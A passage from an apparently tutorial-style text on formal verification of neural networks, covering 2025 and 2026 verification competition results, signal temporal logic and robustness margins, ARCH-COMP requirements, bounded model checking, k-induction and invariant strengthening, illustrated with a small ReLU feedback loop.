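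Katz and colleagues tested Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, on eight simple satisfiable ACAS Xu queries, using a very large constant in place of such bounds. Gurobi solved three in about a second each and timed out after four hours on the other five. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. The loose constant probably explains part of this gap, so the test is weak evidence about how mixed-integer programming performs with good bounds. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2025 and 2026 competitions, still uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks, after computing tight bounds by another method.

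NeuralSAT adds clause learning, a technique from solvers for logical formulas. It treats "this ReLU is active" as a true-or-false variable and uses an over-approximation to check whether a partial choice of cases is possible. When a choice fails, the solver records the combination responsible and never tries it again. In the example, h₂ can be active only if z is at least 0.5, so "h₁ inactive, h₂ active" is impossible, and the solver would learn the clause "h₁ is active or h₂ is inactive". This saves no work with two ReLUs, but in a large search where many branches fail for the same reason, one short clause can rule out thousands of them.

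α,β-CROWN gives up exact linear programming for bounds that a graphics processor (GPU) can compute quickly. It encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines and substitutes these backwards from the output until only the inputs remain. For h₂ in the example, the lower line is h₂ ≥ α(2z − 1), which is valid for any α between 0 and 1. With the same upper line for h₁ as before, this gives

y ≤ (z + 1)/2 − α(2z − 1)

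For z between −1 and 1, the right-hand side has a maximum of 3 when α = 1 and 1 when α = 0. At α = 1/4 the terms in z cancel, leaving 0.75, the same bound as the triangle relaxation. The tool finds good values of α by gradient steps, much like training a network's weights. The β in its name refers to splits. In the branch where z ≥ 0, adding βz to the right-hand side keeps the bound valid for any β ≥ 0, and the tool adjusts β to make the bound as low as possible.

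These calculations consist mainly of matrix multiplications, so a GPU can bound many subproblems at once. Each bound may be looser than an exact method's, but the tool has time for many more splits. This helps most on large image networks, where solving a linear program for every subproblem would take too long.

### Results of the 2026 competition

α,β-CROWN won the competition in July 2026, deciding 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. Ladner and colleagues report that tools earned 10 points for a correct SAT or UNSAT answer, nothing for an unknown or a timeout, and minus 150 for a wrong answer. Speed earned no bonus as long as a tool met the time limit. For each of the 24 benchmarks, the organisers rescaled the points so that the best tool scored 100, which stops benchmarks with many queries from dominating the total.

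Each team chose one of three cloud computers that cost the same to rent. Ten of the 13 picked a machine with 32 virtual processors and a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. The three that chose a machine with 64 virtual processors and no GPU finished ninth, eleventh and twelfth.

| Tool and place | Method | SAT | UNSAT | Score out of 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN (1) | Bound propagation on a GPU, with branching | 1,182 | 1,982 | 2,344.0 |
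| Vibecheck (2) | Several kinds of bound, with branching on a GPU | 1,161 | 1,947 | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT (3) | Geometric enclosures, with branching | 1,093 | 1,586 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT (4) | Clause learning with over-approximations | 998 | 1,639 | 1,725.5 |
| SuperSimple (9) | Gradient search, then bounds without branching | 1,007 | 544 | 665.3 |

SuperSimple, the deliberately basic entry, found 85% as many violations as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Branching therefore matters far more for proving requirements than for refuting them. The proof percentage would probably be higher on everyday queries, because the designers of several benchmarks removed queries that simple bounds could already prove.

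Vibecheck was new in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. It finished 65 points behind a verifier based on years of published research, and the organisers penalised none of its answers in the main track.

α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, when it decided 2,575 queries, 1,082 as SAT and 1,493 as UNSAT. The scoring and the choice of machines were the same, but Kaulen and colleagues list only 16 benchmarks in that year's main track. The rise to 3,164 therefore reflects a larger set of queries as well as any improvement in the tool.

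A lower-ranked tool can still be the right choice for a particular network. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* found that the best verifiers complement one another and that none consistently dominates. In the 2022 competition, for instance, nnenum solved many queries that PeregriNN could not, and vice versa. The 2026 competition had a clearer leader in α,β-CROWN, which had the best or joint-best score on 21 of the 24 benchmarks. However, nnenum, which came eleventh overall, matched it on two of them, deciding every query about the remaining life of aircraft parts and about the taxiing controller.

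### Why parameter count does not predict difficulty

The networks in the main track range from about 100 parameters (weights and constants) to 138 million, and the largest was not the hardest.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Decided by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU: stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| ViT: small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
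| CIFAR-100: image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| TLLVerifyBench: synthetic networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| VGGNet16: an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The size of the input region is one reason. Some VGGNet16 queries let only one pixel change, so the inputs to most ReLUs barely vary and stay on one side of zero. The drone queries cover whole rings of states around the controller's target. The controller is among the smallest networks in the competition, yet only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided all 80 queries, and the next-best tool decided nine.

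A query also becomes harder when the requirement holds by only a small margin. On the example network, interval arithmetic proves that y is at most 1, and the triangle relaxation proves that it is at most 0.75, both without splitting. Proving that y is at most 0.6 requires a split.

The strongest evidence that undecided ReLUs drive the cost comes from ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. It does this by turning decided ReLUs into undecided ones. To see how this is possible, take a ReLU that is always active and so simply copies its input v. For any constant c,

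v = c + ReLU(v − c) − ReLU(c − v)

If c lies inside v's range, both new ReLUs are undecided, although the result is still v. The verifier's extra work comes from the new case splits rather than from the slight increase in network size.

How a network is trained also affects how hard it is to verify. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, tested α,β-CROWN on image classifiers trained to withstand small perturbations, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. For one architecture, the verifier timed out on 1,433 of 10,000 images when the network was trained and tested for perturbations of 2/255, but on only 132 when it was trained and tested for 8/255, even though those queries covered much larger regions. This is partly because the second network misclassifies more of the original images, which are therefore already counterexamples. But timeouts also fell as a share of correctly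 classified images, from about 17% to 2%. Training against larger perturbations probably leaves fewer ReLUs undecided.

The type of layer also affects how much computation verification takes. Vision transformers multiply computed values together and use smooth functions, which straight lines enclose less tightly than they enclose a ReLU. The vision transformer benchmark somewhat exaggerates the difficulty, because its designers removed queries that a simple bound could prove or a gradient search could refute. The tool ACT returned UNSAT on all 200 queries. But the benchmark is unlikely to expose a false proof, as its designers warn, because it has almost no easily found counterexamples.

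Parameter count does affect memory use, since a verifier stores bounds and lines for every layer. Duong et al. address this in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* by breaking a query into a sequence of smaller ones. The verifier proves that the first part of a network keeps its outputs within some set, then uses that set as the input range for the next part. If the set is too loose to prove the requirement, the method refines it. On 140 requirements for seven networks, the method verified nearly seven times as many as existing tools did.

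### Counting unsafe inputs

A SAT answer means that at least one input is unsafe, but the network could fail on one input in a billion or on half of them. If the inputs come from a finite set, such as images with whole-number pixel values, we can also ask how many are unsafe, which is a harder problem. In the construction from 3-SAT, each choice of true and false that satisfies the formula corresponds to exactly one counterexample, so a program that counts counterexamples also counts the formula's solutions. Counting counterexamples is therefore #P-complete (pronounced "sharp-P complete"), meaning that it is among the hardest problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem. Counting solutions remains #P-complete even if every clause has two parts instead of three, although a computer can quickly decide whether such a formula has a solution.

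For inputs that are real numbers, the corresponding question is what share of the allowed region is unsafe. The example network violates requirement A exactly when z lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and these inputs make up 10% of the input square. To calculate this share exactly, a solver has to measure the unsafe part of every linear case and add the results, whereas it could answer SAT after finding one counterexample. NNV can construct the complete set of counterexamples for some networks in this way.

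Branch and bound can also approximate the unsafe share of the inputs. Subproblems that the solver proves safe add nothing to this share, those it proves entirely unsafe add their whole volume, and the volume of the undecided ones is the uncertainty. Random sampling takes even less computation. For requirement A, 10,000 random inputs would usually give an estimate within 0.6 percentage points of the true 10%, but a sample that size would almost certainly miss an unsafe share of one in a million.

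## Writing safety requirements over sequences

The queries described so far concern one run of a network or a comparison of two runs. A requirement on a closed loop, such as "the aircraft never collide", concerns a sequence of runs. Before a solver can search for a violation, an engineer has to define which sequences the system can produce and which of them break the requirement.

### Traces and transition systems

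A trace is the sequence of inputs, states and outputs that one run of a system produces. The state contains everything about the present that affects what can happen next. In a two-aircraft encounter, for example, it includes the positions, headings and speeds of both aircraft and the previous advisory. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson, 2026) uses traces that contain only the initial state, the input signal and the output signal. If nothing in the system is random, the initial state and the inputs determine everything else.

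A transition system describes all of a system's possible traces. It consists of a set of states, a set of initial states and a set of allowed steps, which are pairs (s, s′) such that the system can move from s to s′. A sequence of states is a possible trace if it begins in an initial state and every move is an allowed step. A state can have several allowed successors, so the model can include an unpredictable pilot or gust of wind. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) also labels each state with the simple statements that are true in it, such as "the robot is in the break room".

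A loop with a single number x as its state is enough to show the main ideas. At each step, a network reads x and computes u, and x then takes a new value x′:

```
u  = 4·ReLU(x − 0.8)
x′ = 0.5x + u
```

The requirement is that x never exceeds 1. Without the network, x would halve at every step. The network does nothing while x is at most 0.8, but above that it pushes x upwards, so it is a bad controller. Each state has exactly one successor, so the start determines the whole trace. The first two steps from three different starts are:

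```
0.5,   0.25,   0.125
0.9,   0.85,   0.625
0.93,  0.985,  1.2325
```

The first two traces continue to fall towards zero. The third breaks the requirement at its second step.

### Safety and liveness

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided requirements into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. Earlier work had proved that a program stops, and that its answer is right if it does. Lamport later recalled that he had to generalise these two ideas because he studied programs in which several processes run side by side, and few of them were supposed to stop. Controllers usually aren't supposed to stop either.

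Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave both terms exact definitions. They treat a requirement P as the set of infinite traces that meet it:

- P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that brings the whole trace into P.

The finite beginning in the first definition is often called a bad prefix. For the loop, the sequence 0.93, 0.985, 1.2325 is a bad prefix because no later value of x can undo the violation.

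"The car eventually brakes" is a liveness property. After an hour without braking, the car could still brake in the next second, so no finite trace violates it. "The car brakes within 2 seconds" is a safety property, because two seconds without braking are a bad prefix. In general, a requirement that refers only to times before some fixed limit is a safety property, since a long enough finite trace shows whether it holds. The version with a deadline is usually more useful for a controller, because a car that brakes an hour late still satisfies the version without one.

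These definitions depend only on the requirement, not on what a particular system can do. If someone cuts the car's brake line, an engineer can prove from a model of the car that it violates "eventually brakes", but could never prove this from a recording of the car, however long.

Some requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. "The car stays in its lane until it stops" has a safety part, that the car does not leave its lane before stopping, and a liveness part, that it does stop. Alpern and Schneider proved that every requirement is a combination of one safety property and one liveness property. This division is useful because the two parts need different proofs. A safety proof shows that the system never leaves some set of acceptable states, while a liveness proof shows that the system makes progress that must eventually reach the goal.

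### Temporal logic and STL

Words such as "until" and "after" are ambiguous in English, so engineers write these requirements in a temporal logic. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli brought to program verification in 1977, adds four operators to "and", "or", "not" and "implies". The examples use the loop's trace from 0.9.

| Operator | True at a step if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| next φ | φ is true at the following step | next (x < 0.9) is true, because x₁ = 0.85 |
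| eventually φ | φ is true now or at some later step | eventually (x < 0.7) is true, because x₂ = 0.625 |
| always φ | φ is true now and at every later step | always (x ≤ 1) is true |
| φ until ψ | ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every step before that | (x > 0.8) until (x < 0.7) is true |

Papers usually write these operators as ○, ◇, □ and U, or as the letters X, F, G and U.

LTL counts steps but does not measure time. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic (2004) introduced in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, applies to real-valued signals and attaches a time interval to each temporal operator. An STL formula has one of four forms:

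```
f(x) ≥ 0
not φ
φ and ψ
φ until[a,b] ψ
```

Here φ and ψ are themselves formulas, and f is a function of the signals' current values. To require a speed v of at most 120, for example, the engineer writes 120 − v ≥ 0. The other operators are abbreviations:

```
φ or ψ           =  not (not φ and not ψ)
φ implies ψ      =  (not φ) or ψ
eventually[a,b] φ  =  true until[a,b] φ
always[a,b] φ      =  not eventually[a,b] (not φ)
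```

At time t, "always[a,b] φ" holds if φ holds at every time from t + a to t + b, and "eventually[a,b] φ" holds if φ holds at some time in that range. "φ until[a,b] ψ" holds if ψ holds at some time t′ in that range and φ holds from t up to t′. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at time 0. Each interval is measured from the time at which its operator is evaluated, so nested intervals add up. For example, at time 0, "always[0,10] eventually[0,2] φ" depends on φ at times up to 12.

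Definitions of "until" differ on whether φ must hold at the endpoints t and t′. The definition in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits* (Maler and Ničković) doesn't require φ to hold at either endpoint, while the yes-or-no definition in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) requires it at both. The "until" example in the table is true under the first definition but false under the second, because x cannot be above 0.8 and below 0.7 at the same moment. An engineer therefore has to know which definition a tool uses.

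### Requirements from the 2026 ARCH benchmarks

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that analyse systems with both continuous and discrete behaviour. In its falsification category, tools search for traces that violate given requirements, all of which have time limits. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) lists that year's requirements as STL formulas.

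The first concerns a car with an automatic transmission. Its speed v must stay below 120 for 20 seconds:

```
always[0,20] (v < 120)
```

The inputs are the throttle (0 to 100) and the brake (0 to 325), and both can vary during the run. A counterexample is a pair of throttle and brake signals that brings the speed to 120 or more at some moment in the first 20 seconds.

Another benchmark concerns a system that stops an F-16 fighter aircraft from hitting the ground. The formula has the same form:

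```
always[0,15] (altitude > 0)
```

This model has 16 continuous variables but no input that changes during the flight. Only the initial roll, pitch and yaw angles vary, so three numbers are enough to specify a counterexample.

The third system is a neural network that controls the position of a levitating magnet. An operator sets a reference position Ref, and the magnet's actual position Pos has to settle near it after each change. The formula allows an error of 0.005 + 0.03·|Ref|, which is 0.065 when Ref is 2. Writing "error" for |Pos − Ref| and "tol" for this tolerance, the requirement is:

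```
always[1,37] ( error > tol
               implies eventually[0,2] always[0,1] (error < tol) )
```

The innermost part, "always[0,1] (error < tol)", means that the error stays below the tolerance for one second. "Eventually[0,2]" requires this one-second period to begin within two seconds. The implication applies this requirement whenever the error is too large, and the outer "always" checks it at every moment from 1 to 37 seconds. Any large error triggers the requirement, whether or not the reference has changed, so the formula also covers a magnet that drifts away while the reference stays constant.

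Maler and Ničković use a similar pattern for an electronic circuit. Whenever a trigger signal rises, the size of another signal must drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. Their formula does refer to an event, the trigger's change from false to true.

The operator "next" has no direct meaning for continuous signals, because no moment comes immediately after another. It appears in one group of transmission requirements, which state that a car that has just changed gear must stay in the new gear for 2.5 seconds. The competition therefore defines "next φ" as "eventually[0.001,0.1] φ", which means that φ must hold at some moment between 0.001 and 0.1 seconds later.

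### The margin

A yes-or-no verdict treats a car that reaches a speed of 119.9 in the same way as one that never passes 60. The margin, which the STL literature calls robustness, is a number that also measures how far a trace is from violating the requirement. Donzé and Maler define it recursively, starting from the innermost parts of the formula:

| Formula | Margin at time t |
|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ 0 | the value of f(x) at t |
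| not φ | minus the margin of φ |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two margins |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two margins |
| always[a,b] φ | the minimum margin of φ from t + a to t + b |
| eventually[a,b] φ | the maximum margin of φ from t + a to t + b |

"And" and "always" take the minimum margin because a single failure breaks them, while "or" and "eventually" take the maximum because one success is enough. For "φ until[a,b] ψ", each candidate time t′ is assigned the smaller of ψ's margin at t′ and φ's lowest margin before t′, and the formula's margin is the largest of these values.

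For the loop, the requirement over two steps is that x₀, x₁ and x₂ are all at most 1, so the margin is the smallest of the three differences:

| Start | 1 − x₀ | 1 − x₁ | 1 − x₂ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.375 | 0.1 |
| 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.015 | −0.2325 | −0.2325 |

Nested operators work the same way. With time measured in steps, "eventually[0,1] always[0,1] (x ≤ 0.88)" has a margin of 0.03 on the trace from 0.9. The differences 0.88 − x are −0.02, 0.03 and 0.255. The inner "always" takes the minimum of each neighbouring pair, giving −0.02 at step 0 and 0.03 at step 1, and "eventually" takes the larger of these.

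A trace satisfies the formula if its margin is positive and violates it if the margin is negative. If the margin is zero, the trace may do either. For example, a car that reaches exactly 120 violates "v < 120" but satisfies "v ≤ 120", and the margin is zero in both cases.

If a trace satisfies a requirement with margin r, so does every trace on which the values of the functions f always differ by less than r from their values on the first trace. A trace that merely starts close to the first one can still violate the requirement. For example, the trace from 0.9 has margin 0.1, but the trace from 0.93 leads to a violation. The loop amplifies the initial difference of 0.03 to 0.135 after one step and 0.6075 after two, so the second trace does not stay within 0.1 of the first and the guarantee does not cover it.

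Donzé and Maler point out that the margin may not reflect how close a trace came to a deadline. Suppose a car must brake within 2 seconds and the margin depends on brake pressure. Braking after 0.5 or 1.99 seconds gives the same margin if the peak pressure is the same, although a further delay of 0.02 seconds would make the second car fail. They therefore define a separate time margin, which measures how far events can shift before the verdict changes.

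Mixing units can also make a margin misleading. One transmission requirement is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the vehicle's speed stays below 35 for the first 4 seconds. Suppose the engine reaches 3,200 and the speed reaches 40 in those 4 seconds. The engine condition has a margin of −200 and the speed limit has a margin of −5. An implication is an "or" with its first part negated, so the requirement's margin is the larger of 200 and −5. The 200 measures only how far the engine went over 3,000, so a margin that looks comfortable gives no information about the speed.

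The margin is useful even when no proof is needed, because a search can try to reduce it from one simulation to the next. Most of the competition's tools search this way.

### From a formula to constraints

A time-bounded formula over a sequence of steps is shorthand for a longer formula without temporal operators. The engineer gives each variable a separate copy for each step. "Always" then becomes "and" over the copies, and "eventually" becomes "or":

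```
always[0,2] (x ≤ 1)      becomes   x₀ ≤ 1 and x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1
eventually[0,2] (x ≤ 1)  becomes   x₀ ≤ 1 or x₁ ≤ 1 or x₂ ≤ 1
```

As with a single run, the query contains the negated requirement. It also needs one copy of the network and its surroundings for each step, a construction called unrolling. For two steps of the loop, the constraints are:

```
h₀ = ReLU(x₀ − 0.8)
x₁ = 0.5x₀ + 4h₀
h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 0.8)
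x₂ = 0.5x₁ + 4h₁
x₀ > 1 or x₁ > 1 or x₂ > 1
```

With bounds on x₀, this is an ordinary verification query with two ReLUs, so a solver for single runs can handle it without changes. If the bounds include x₀ = 0.93, the trace starting there is a solution.

Nested operators make the formula grow quickly. "Always[0,2] eventually[0,1] φ" becomes

(φ₀ or φ₁) and (φ₁ or φ₂) and (φ₂ or φ₃)

where φₖ is the condition φ at step k. The magnet benchmark has a sample every 0.01 seconds. Its outer "always" therefore covers 3,601 moments, "eventually" covers 201 from each of these, and the inner "always" covers 101 more. Writing everything out would take 3,601 × 201 × 101, or about 73 million, comparisons of the error with the tolerance. Most of them are repetitions. If the engineer introduces one true-or-false variable for "the error stays small for the second starting at step k" and reuses it, about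 1.1 million terms are enough.

The query also includes assumptions about the environment, the simplest of which are limits on the inputs. For example, the magnet's reference must stay between 1 and 3, and in one version of the benchmark its jumps must be at least 3 seconds apart. That spacing matches the formula, which gives the magnet two seconds to settle and then requires it to stay settled for one second. If the reference could jump every half second, even a good controller might fail.

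An engineer can also write an assumption into the formula, as "assumption implies guarantee". *A Science of CPS Robustness* describes this as the typical form for software in cyber-physical systems, where computers control physical processes. A counterexample must satisfy the negation, "assumption and not guarantee", so the solver treats the assumption as another constraint, like an input limit.

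The result applies only when the assumption holds. For instance, the loop has no disturbance, and starting from 0.9, x stays below 1. If a disturbance adds 0.1 to x at the first step, x becomes 0.95 instead of 0.85 and reaches 1.075 at the second. To cover such cases, the engineer adds a variable dₖ to each step, so that xₖ₊₁ = 0.5xₖ + uₖ + dₖ, and limits dₖ to the range the environment can produce. *A Science of CPS Robustness* also describes an extension of LTL with five truth values instead of two. The extension is meant to ensure that a small violation of the assumption leads to at most a small violation of the guarantee.

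### Errors in temporal requirements

An implication is true whenever its first part is false, so a requirement can hold because its trigger never occurs. An ARCH requirement for a car engine limits the error in the air-fuel mixture from 1 to 5 seconds after a sudden throttle change. The throttle must go from below 8.8 to above 40, or the reverse, within 0.05 seconds, and only changes after the first 11 seconds count. If a tester tries a thousand throttle signals without such a change, every trace will satisfy the requirement without testing the mixture. To check that the trigger can occur, the engineer can pose "the trigger never occurs" as a separate requirement and look for a counterexample.

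A missing pair of brackets can create the same problem. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a robot that must never visit a conference room while the room is occupied. They write this as "always busy implies not in the room". By the usual convention, "always" applies only to the word that follows it, so the formula means that if the room is busy at all times, the robot is not in it at the start. If the room is free even once, the formula allows the robot to enter at any time. The intended formula is "always (busy implies not in the room)".

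Violations can also occur between samples. Suppose the F-16 can lose altitude at up to 1,000 feet per second and the simulation records a value every 0.01 seconds. The aircraft can then descend 10 feet between two samples, so a lowest recorded altitude of 4 feet does not prove that it stayed above the ground. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) gives a sufficient condition for ruling out such violations. The engineer makes the formula slightly stricter by widening each "always" interval and narrowing each "eventually" interval by one sampling step at both ends. If the margin over the samples is then larger than the most the signal can change in one step, the continuous signal satisfies the original formula. In this example, a margin of more than 10 feet would be enough, provided the simulation runs slightly past 15 seconds.

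Sampling can also cause false alarms. If a requirement says that something must eventually happen, and it happens only between two samples, a tool that checks only the samples will report a violation. For this reason, Khandait and colleagues could not confirm some of the counterexamples from the tool FalCAuN. In the competition, FalCAuN also could not handle the 0.05-second interval in the throttle requirement, because its time steps were at least half a second long.

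A check with too short a horizon misses later violations. The loop's trace from 0.93 has a positive margin of 0.015 over one step but violates the requirement at the second. From 0.915, x stays below 1 for three steps and reaches about 1.21 at the fourth. A result for a fixed number of steps covers only those steps, and extending it takes an additional argument.

The trace must also be long enough for the formula. Fainekos and Pappas calculate the necessary length by adding the upper limits of nested intervals and taking the largest total. The magnet requirement needs 37 + 2 + 1 = 40 seconds, which is exactly how long the competition simulates. The throttle requirement needs 50 + 5 = 55 seconds, but the minimum simulation time for that model is 51 seconds. If the throttle jumps later than 46 seconds into the simulation, a 51-second simulation ends before the period for checking the mixture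 is over.

How a tool treats the missing part depends on its definitions. Under Maler and Ničković's rules, "eventually" fails if the event has not happened by the end of the trace, which can cause a false alarm, and "always" holds if nothing has gone wrong by then, which can hide a violation. If the magnet simulation stopped at 38 seconds, a magnet that came within tolerance for only the last tenth of a second would count as settled. In a more extreme case from Fainekos and Pappas, a signal lasts 2.4 seconds, the last sample is at 2.0 seconds, and the requirement is "always[2.2,4.2] φ". No sample falls in the interval, so the formula is true whatever the signal does.

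The order of "always" and "eventually" matters too. "Always eventually φ" means that φ keeps recurring, while "eventually always φ" means that φ becomes true at some point and stays true. Manganaris and colleagues use the first form for a robot that has to keep visiting two offices. The second form would require the robot to end up staying in both offices forever, which is impossible.

With time limits, swapping the operators can cause errors in both directions. The magnet has to satisfy "eventually[0,2] always[0,1] (error < tol)". Suppose an engineer writes "always[0,2] eventually[0,1] (error < tol)" instead. A magnet that swings back and forth through the target every half second satisfies this version, although it never settles. A magnet that reaches the target after 1.5 seconds and stays there violates it, because the error was too large throughout the first second. One of the competition's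 requirements does need this order. In a line of five cars, the distance between the last two must reach at least 15 at some point in every 30-second period, but it doesn't have to stay there:

```
always[0,70] eventually[0,30] (y₅ − y₄ ≥ 15)
```

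## Searching sequences of fixed length and extending the result by induction

Bounded model checking unrolls a system for a fixed number of steps and looks for a violation within them. Engineers use induction to cover runs of any length, which requires another query about what a single step, or a short sequence of steps, can do.

### Bounded model checking

The engineer first writes three sets of constraints. I(x) describes the initial states, T(x, x′) describes the steps the system can take from x to x′, and B(x) describes the bad states, which break the requirement. The search then runs as follows:

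1. Set the depth k to 1.
2. Copy the network k times, once for each step, and give each copy its own variables.
3. Link each state to the next with T, which combines the network's output with the response of its surroundings.
4. Require the first state to satisfy I and at least one state to satisfy B.
5. Solve the query. If it is SAT, stop, because the solution is a trace that violates the requirement.
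6. If it is UNSAT, raise k by 1 and return to step 2.

At depth k, the solver looks for states x₀ to xₖ that satisfy:

```
I(x₀) and T(x₀, x₁) and … and T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ)
and (B(x₀) or B(x₁) or … or B(xₖ))
```

In the one-number example loop, T is x′ = 0.5x + 4·ReLU(x − 0.8) and B is x > 1. If x starts between 0 and 0.93, the query is UNSAT at depth 1, because x₁ is at most 0.985. At depth 2 it is SAT, with the trace 0.93, 0.985, 1.2325.

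An UNSAT answer at depth k does not show that step k + 1 is safe. Suppose x starts at no more than 0.914 in one system and no more than 0.9143 in another. The search returns UNSAT for both at every depth up to 5. The first system is safe at every step, because x never rises from any of its starting values. In the second, starting at 0.9143 takes x above 1 at the sixth step.

Checking longer sequences quickly requires much more computation. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) point out in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* that k copies of a network with n ReLUs have up to 2ᵏⁿ combinations of cases, compared with 2ⁿ for a single run. They built whiRL, a tool that applies bounded model checking to controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards for the results of its actions. The tool joins the copies into one larger network and passes the query to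 the solver Marabou.

T is usually the hardest part to write, because the surroundings can respond in many ways. When an exact description would be too complex, Eliyahu and colleagues use an over-approximation that may allow impossible steps, so someone has to check any counterexample. It is also easy to link the wrong variables. In one of their worked examples, there are three copies of a network with two inputs, and each input may change by at most 0.5 per step. The printed formula instead limits the difference between the first copy's two inputs. This is probably a misprint, but a solver would still run the query and return a result.

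### k-induction

Ordinary induction shows that a requirement holds at the start and that no step from a safe state breaks it. k-induction assumes more about the past, namely that the last k states were all safe. It uses two queries:

- The **base query** looks for a run from an initial state with a bad state among its first k states. This is bounded model checking to depth k − 1.
- The **step query** looks for k safe states in a row, starting anywhere, followed by a bad one.

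```
T(x₀, x₁) and … and T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ)
and not B(x₀) and … and not B(xₖ₋₁) and B(xₖ)
```

If both queries are UNSAT, the system is safe forever. If a run did reach a bad state, its first bad state could not be among the first k states, because the base query is UNSAT. It would therefore have to follow k safe states, which is impossible because the step query is also UNSAT.

If the base query is SAT, its solution is a real violation. A SAT answer to the step query is inconclusive, because the sequence may begin in a state that the system never reaches. A larger k can rule out such sequences, because they must then include more earlier states. For example, suppose x starts between 0 and 0.4, halves at every step and can never exceed 1, and the bad states lie between 0.45 and 0.5. For k = 1 the step query is SAT, because 0.9 leads to 0.45. For k = 2 it is UNSAT, because the state two steps before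 a bad state would have to be at least 1.8, which exceeds 1.

In the example loop, raising k never helps. If x starts between 0 and 0.5, it never rises, so the system is safe. Yet the step query has a solution for every k:

| k | Safe states | Bad state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.075 |
| 2 | 0.93, 0.985 | 1.2325 |
| 3 | 0.916, 0.922, 0.949 | 1.0705 |

The cause is a fixed point at 32/35, or about 0.914, where x′ equals x. Just above it, the distance from the fixed point grows 4.5-fold at each step, so a state close enough to it can take any number of steps to exceed 1. For k = 10, a state about 0.00000003 above the fixed point is close enough. The system never reaches these states from its permitted starts, but the step query does not take the starts into account.

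Some tools also require the states in the step query to all differ. If a system has finitely many states, this requirement guarantees that k-induction eventually gives an answer. It does not help with the loop, where x can take infinitely many values and the states in each of these sequences already differ.

### Strengthening the invariant

The solution is to prove something stronger than the requirement. An invariant is a set of states that contains every starting state and that the system never leaves. The set "x is at most 1" is not an invariant of the loop, because a step from 0.95 leaves it. The set "x is at most 0.9" is one, as three queries confirm:

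| What to show | Query | Why it is UNSAT |
|---|---|---|
| The set contains every start | 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 and x > 0.9 | No start exceeds 0.5 |
| No step leaves the set | x ≤ 0.9 and x′ > 0.9 | The largest x′ is 0.85 |
| The set contains no bad state | x ≤ 0.9 and x > 1 | The limits contradict each other |

Together the two queries prove that the loop is safe for any number of steps. Only the second contains the network, and it needs just one copy. Strengthening the claim makes the proof easier because the claim is also the assumption about the state before the step. Assuming that x is at most 0.9 excludes the states just above the fixed point.

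Any limit from 0.5 to 32/35 would work, and a binary search can find nearly the largest. The limit 0.5 passes the second query and 1 fails it. Trying the midpoint each time, the engineer finds that 0.75 and 0.875 pass, 0.9375 fails and 0.90625 passes. These four queries show that the loop is safe from any start between 0 and 0.90625. The failure at 0.9375 shows only that the set with that limit is not an invariant, so the loop may still be safe from every start in it.

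No algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every safe system, so tools search for invariants of a particular form or check a candidate that an engineer supplies. Even the check can be difficult, because the second query combines a network with the equations of its surroundings. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2023) divides this work between two solvers. A network verifier calculates a range for the controller's outputs, and a general-purpose solver checks that no output in this range takes the system out of the set. In the example loop, x between 0 and 0.9 gives u between 0 and 0.4, so x′ is at most 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.4 = 0.85. If the range is too wide to complete the proof, the method splits the set into smaller boxes and checks each one separately.

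They tested this on controllers that steer an object through a two-dimensional region. For a network with two layers of 56 ReLUs, one solver working on the whole query took 20 minutes, while the divided method took 0.4 seconds. On larger networks, the single solver always timed out after an hour, but the divided method took at most about five seconds, even with two layers of 1,024 ReLUs. The divided method confirmed the same hand-written invariant for 17 of the 18 controllers and refuted it for the other. That controller may still be safe, because a different invariant might work.

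### Aurora: violations and proofs for a congestion controller

Aurora is a neural network that decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Sending too fast congests the connection and loses data, while sending too slowly wastes capacity. Aurora's 30 inputs are three statistics for each of its last ten decisions: whether delays are rising, how long they are compared with the shortest delay so far, and the ratio of data sent to data received. A positive output raises the sending rate, a negative one lowers it, and zero leaves it unchanged. Eliyahu and colleagues replaced the 48 smooth units in Aurora's hidden layer with ReLUs and retrained it, so their results apply to the retrained version.

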